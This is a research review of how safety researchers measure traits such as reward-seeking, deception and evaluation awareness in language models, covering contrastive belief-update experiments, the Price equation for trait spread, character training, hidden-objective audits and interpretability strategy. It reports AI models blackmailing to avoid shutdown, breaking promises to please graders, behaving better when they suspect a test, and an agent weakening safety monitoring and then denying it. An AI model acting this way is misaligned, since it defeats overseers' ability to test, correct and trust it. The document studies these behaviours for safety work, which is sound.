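The honesty direction and the persona vectors provide only half of a reduction. They offer something like a bridge law, "the model shows this trait if its activations lie far along v", but nobody has derived from the weights why moving along v makes a model recommend illegal acts without changing the facts it states. Wang and colleagues say that such a derivation may require work on circuits. Attribution graphs supply derivations, but each one covers a single prompt and relies on groups of features that people assembled.

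A blind search would show how much the result depends on knowing the trait in advance. One team would fine-tune a set of models, giving only some of them an unusual trait, and a second team would receive only the activations and the training data. If the second team could name the trait and identify the models that had it, the trait would be recoverable from lower-level information. Wang and colleagues' ranking without test questions partly does this, but they knew what they were looking for, and they studied a conspicuous trait after brief training.

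To test whether a direction corresponds to one trait, researchers would need training sets that raise flattery without raising malice, and others that do the reverse. Each vector should then track only its own trait. Researchers should also try the same procedure on made-up traits and untrained networks, because flexible methods easily find an algorithm in random weights. Erasing the direction should remove the trait and prevent it from returning, even on prompts where later layers might compensate.

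The most direct test of whether the trait is autonomous is to have two forecasters predict a model's behaviour in situations unlike any it has met. One would see the model's past behaviour and a description of its character, and the other would also see its activations. If the second forecaster did no better, the trait would screen off the activations for that purpose. For the toxic persona, early evidence suggests the second forecaster would do better, because the feature's activation was already rising in models that had given no misaligned answer.

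## Safety tests and audits that use concepts such as deception and reward-seeking

People who test models for safety usually have to predict behavior without seeing the model's activations. They put a model in a test situation, watch what it does, and call it honest, deceptive or reward-seeking. These words are useful for safety only if they also predict what the model will do in situations that weren't designed as tests.

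### Pleasing the grader or helping the user

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a *grader* (often an automated program) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model can get high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second strategy *reward-seeking*. For example, a coding agent might report a failed test because the user needs to know, or because it expects the grader to check. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of agent behave identically, so developers can't tell them apart by watching them in training.

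Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition is interventionist, so researchers can test for reward-seeking by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too. But it is hard to change only that belief. If researchers state the grader's preference in the prompt, the model may not believe them, or may realise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users over graders because graders would reward that.

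So the researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as company style guides and training manuals, that treat the preference as an established fact. The documents describe what somebody wants but never how AI models behave, which leaves the models no behaviour to copy.

Their first version changed one belief at a time and didn't work. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that European law required a certain style of code, it concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that wants to help users might guess that users like whatever the grader rewards. The final version therefore sets two authorities against each other:

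1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones.
2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies write programs, and the researchers count how many of the programs use mostly double quotation marks.

If R is the share that do, the measure is

R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double).

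A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. In their main results, the researchers compare odds instead of percentages, because a percentage near 0% or 100% has little room to change. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on a set of short programming tasks.

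They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little over the run. If the later copies had simply absorbed documents more readily, all the gaps should have grown.

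The behavior tested in the quotation-mark experiment was harmless, so another experiment tested honesty. The model had promised its supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
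| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. It mostly stopped breaking the promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on the grading.

This is a strong case for a higher-level concept. Højmark and colleagues altered the models' weights to change what the models believed, but they didn't have to interpret any weights or activations to find a difference that an ordinary honesty test could have missed.

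The finding may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training differed in many ways from the training in the original experiment, so it is unclear which kinds of training produce reward-seeking, or how much training it takes.

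It is also unclear which motives count as reward-seeking. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other aim. Both follow the grader while it has power over them, but they may behave very differently once it has none. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that people who focus on reward miss related motives that are about as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model might care about being the version its developers keep, and not about its score on the current task. "Reward-seeking" could turn out to be like "jade", a single name for two different minerals, in which case we could learn little about the other motives from evidence about one of them.

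### How training spreads traits

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* in 2026. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research address questions such as why reward-seeking might grow during training. Their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, mathematically describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

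Varied training can favour reward-seeking over habits specific to each type of task. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If there are only ten types of task, it can learn a separate habit for each type and practise each habit 100 times. If every task is of a different type, each habit is practised only once, but the strategy of working out what the grader will reward can be practised 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability raises the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

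Training can also spread a trait that the grader ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers flatter the user but only 20% of the wrong ones do. Flattery then appears in 40% of all answers. If a round of training makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong answer 0.8 times as likely, the share of flattering answers becomes

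0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44.

Flattery has risen by four percentage points, although the grader looked only at correctness. (These numbers are invented too.) In general,

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs).

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, ω is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability, Cov measures how much s and ω vary together, and E is an average. The second term covers changes in a given answer's s. It is zero in the example, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model gives it. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

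Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured rise in this behavior.

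The Price equation alone is not a theory of traits in the way that population genetics is a theory of genes. Population genetics would be a good precedent for an autonomous science, because biologists worked out much of it in the 1920s, long before they knew what genes were made of. But the Price equation holds for any population whose make-up changes, whatever the cause, so an experiment can show that researchers sampled enough answers but can't refute the equation. Researchers also need both the old and the new version of the model to calculate ω, so they can use the equation to explain a change but not to forecast it.

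Biologists can make forecasts because they also have rules of inheritance. If they know how common a gene variant is and how it affects survival and mating, they can use Mendel's rules to estimate how common it will be in the next generation. The variant normally passes on unchanged. Nobody has found a comparable unit for the traits of a model. If researchers define a trait as a direction in the activations, that direction may shift during training, which makes the second term of the equation hard to interpret. Soubki and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by training only the layers after the one they measured. An advantage of the higher-level definition, in which a trait is defined by the model's answers, is that it doesn't have this problem.

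A closer comparison is with animal breeders, who measure how traits such as milk yield and fertility vary together in a herd and use this to predict how selecting for one will affect the other. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to make similar predictions about language models. A research group fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 traits, measured the effect on all 24, and invited other people to predict the results before publishing them. The score measured how well a prediction ranked the effects. An uninformed prediction would score about 0, and the maximum was roughly 0.85. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30, and the best outside entry scored 0.36 or 0.28, depending on how the organisers counted the predictions it had left blank. Existing ideas about which traits go together therefore do better than guessing,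 but leave most of the pattern unexplained.

Apollo's prediction about varied training goes further than the Price equation because it could be wrong. It refers to strategies and environments but not to weights. If it holds across large models, it will be the kind of regularity that an autonomous science of traits needs. It would still not predict which general strategy a particular model learns first, which may depend on what the model already represents.

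### Whether good character carries over

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some, for example, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares ways of preventing such behavior in older Claude models.

Training the model on good responses to dilemmas like those in the test improved its score on the test, but not in separate audits. The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. In these conversations nobody threatens the model and it has no one to blackmail, but its misbehaviour on the original test fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. According to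 Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. Clauday also reports that training on responses that included ethical deliberation cut blackmail from 22% to 3%, while the same responses without the deliberation cut it only to 15%.

The persona selection model can explain this difference. Many kinds of character, including some that are only careful, would refrain from blackmail in a scenario that resembles an exam. Fewer would give a stranger patient and thoughtful ethical advice, so the advice is better evidence about which character the training rewards. Someone who described the two sets of training data only as tokens would have had no reason to expect one to work better.

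In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that a trait such as honesty does not screen off the context, and that knowing a model's task would still help a good deal in predicting whether it will lie. Højmark and colleagues allow for this by defining reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of tasks. They warn that a model may seek reward in agentic work but not in ordinary chat.

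The two findings are compatible. The training on test-like cases that failed to carry over is an example of what Lindsey describes, and the advice shows that some training does better. OpenAI has also reported success with reinforcement learning on realistic conversations, in fields such as health, law and engineering, that tested traits like honesty and openness to correction under pressure. The trained model did better than a comparison model on most of more than 50 separate tests. But a model could improve on average across many tests and still behave as badly as before in a few settings.

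Psychologists have had the same trouble with people. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal. They found that a child's honesty in one setting was a poor guide to their honesty in another. Later psychologists replied that an average over many settings predicts a person's average behaviour quite well. "Honest" can likewise be a useful summary of a model's average behaviour, but it is less useful to a developer worried about a particular setting that nobody has tested.

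### When a model suspects a test

A test is also a setting, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

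Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 40% of runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, they will see misbehaviour in only 2%, and will have about a 36% chance of seeing none in 50 runs. In both cases, the model is equally dangerous when it thinks a situation is real.

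A model may mention that it could be in a test without behaving any differently because of it. Testers need to know whether its good behaviour depends on the suspicion. This is hard to find out by making the tests more realistic, because testers can't be sure that the model is convinced. Researchers with access to the activations can try to weaken the suspicion directly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to the thought that a situation was a test, and weakened them while the model ran. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this work as its main example of what interpretability is for. The researchers started with a psychological concept, the suspicion of being tested, and used the activations to change it, which rewording the test could not guarantee.

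### A false denial with two explanations

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent is too determined to finish its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

On the harmless account, the agent treated the monitoring as one more obstacle, and its denial was careless, like many of coding agents' false reports about tests. On the other account, it knew what it had done and hid it. Both accounts fit what the agent did and said, but they lead to different predictions. If the agent was careless, clearer instructions and a better record of its actions should help. If it was concealing something, it may conceal other things too, and clearer instructions may only teach it what to hide.

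Internal evidence could help investigators decide between concealment and carelessness. They could first check whether, when the agent denied changing the monitoring, its activations still carried the information that it had. If not, the agent wasn't lying in the ordinary sense, because it no longer had that information. If so, investigators could restart the agent from the same point many times, which isn't possible with a human suspect, and alter one thing in the activations each time. If the agent also represented how its overseers would react, and admitted the change whenever investigators suppressed that representation, that would be good evidence of concealment. If suppressing it made no difference, carelessness would look more likely.

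Højmark and colleagues describe two cases in which Anthropic used internal evidence of this kind to study reward-seeking. A monitor that read Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found a representation of the grader, and when they steered the model against it, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell. The second result is more informative because it shows that the model was using the representation.

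Researchers still have to decide what counts as a lie before they can train a lie detector on a model's activations. A detector trained on simple lies in conversation might also fail on an agent in the middle of a long task, just as a behavioural test might. OpenAI could make some progress without interpretability. It could use Højmark's method to give copies of the agent opposite beliefs about whether its overseers reward candour, and see whether the denials change.

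### Searching for a hidden aim

The October investigators knew which statement was false. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The auditors had to search the model for an unwanted trait without knowing what it was or how it had come about.

This model also recommended chocolate for soup in the work on attribution graphs. The researchers wanted to give it the aim of pleasing reward models, the systems that score answers in much of today's training. They first trained it on invented documents about reward models' errors, then rewarded it for exploiting some of those errors and trained it not to admit its aim.

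Four teams then looked for anything worrying. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not identify the objective.

This is evidence that behaviour alone can be a poor basis for an audit. The game doesn't show how much of the difference came from reading activations, because the unsuccessful team also had no access to the training data. Documents that describe reward models' errors are a very large clue, and the training data of a model with a real hidden aim might contain no such documents. In a follow-up without the training data, autoencoder features still revealed information about the objective, which strengthens the case for internal evidence.

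The auditors reported that the model was trying to please reward models, which is a higher-level description than saying that certain features were active. A list of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would have been accurate but would not have let them predict the habits that training had never rewarded. The features and the training documents were evidence for the general description, and the predictions came from that description.

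Later games have had less encouraging results. In one, auditors tried to distinguish models that underperformed on purpose from models that were weak at a task. Neither behavioural tests nor simple methods that used the models' internals could do this consistently.

### How much understanding to aim for

If internal evidence is useful mainly for settling questions like these, researchers may not need a full account of how a model works. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind came to this view after several years of trying to reverse-engineer networks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that the team now chooses problems that matter for making very capable AI safe and measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the real problem on today's models and have a clear measure of success. A proxy task for the work on suspicion of tests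 might be to make a model treat an artificial scenario as real. Nanda notes that simple steering did better than more complex methods in that work. His team had earlier found that linear probes, which are also simple, detected harmful requests better than autoencoders did.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding mechanisms is most valuable when behaviour alone can't show which hypothesis is right, as when a model might be scheming (pursuing aims that it hides from its developers). He compares this to fixing a program with a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, instead of printing a few values and guessing at the rest. He also thinks that methods based on understanding are more likely to keep working as models change. As evidence of progress, he points to transformers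 that his team trained so that most of their weights are zero. On simple tasks, such as closing a pair of quotation marks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. However, such models take much more compute to train, and these tasks are far simpler than deceiving an overseer.

Nanda's approach relies heavily on higher-level concepts, because someone has to name a problem before anyone can design a proxy task for it. This reliance is the best argument for continuing some of the work that Gao defends, since researchers who trace mechanisms sometimes find things they weren't looking for, such as a model planning its rhymes. But Gao's programme also needs higher-level concepts, because developers with a complete circuit diagram of an agent would still have to decide which of the things the agent conceals they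 should worry about.

Researchers are still pursuing the ambitious programme. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and lists Gao and Anthropic's Chris Olah among them. The laboratories mix the two approaches. Anthropic publishes attribution graphs and also runs probes while training its models, and OpenAI has supported both Gao's work on circuits and the measurement of reward-seeking through beliefs.

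Apollo Research's tests for scheming are among the best-known uses of higher-level concepts in AI safety, but Apollo has changed its priorities. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) puts these tests second to a "Science of Scheming", which studies how longer tasks and greater situational awareness will affect future models. Apollo still uses tests to suggest hypotheses about current training, but says they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".
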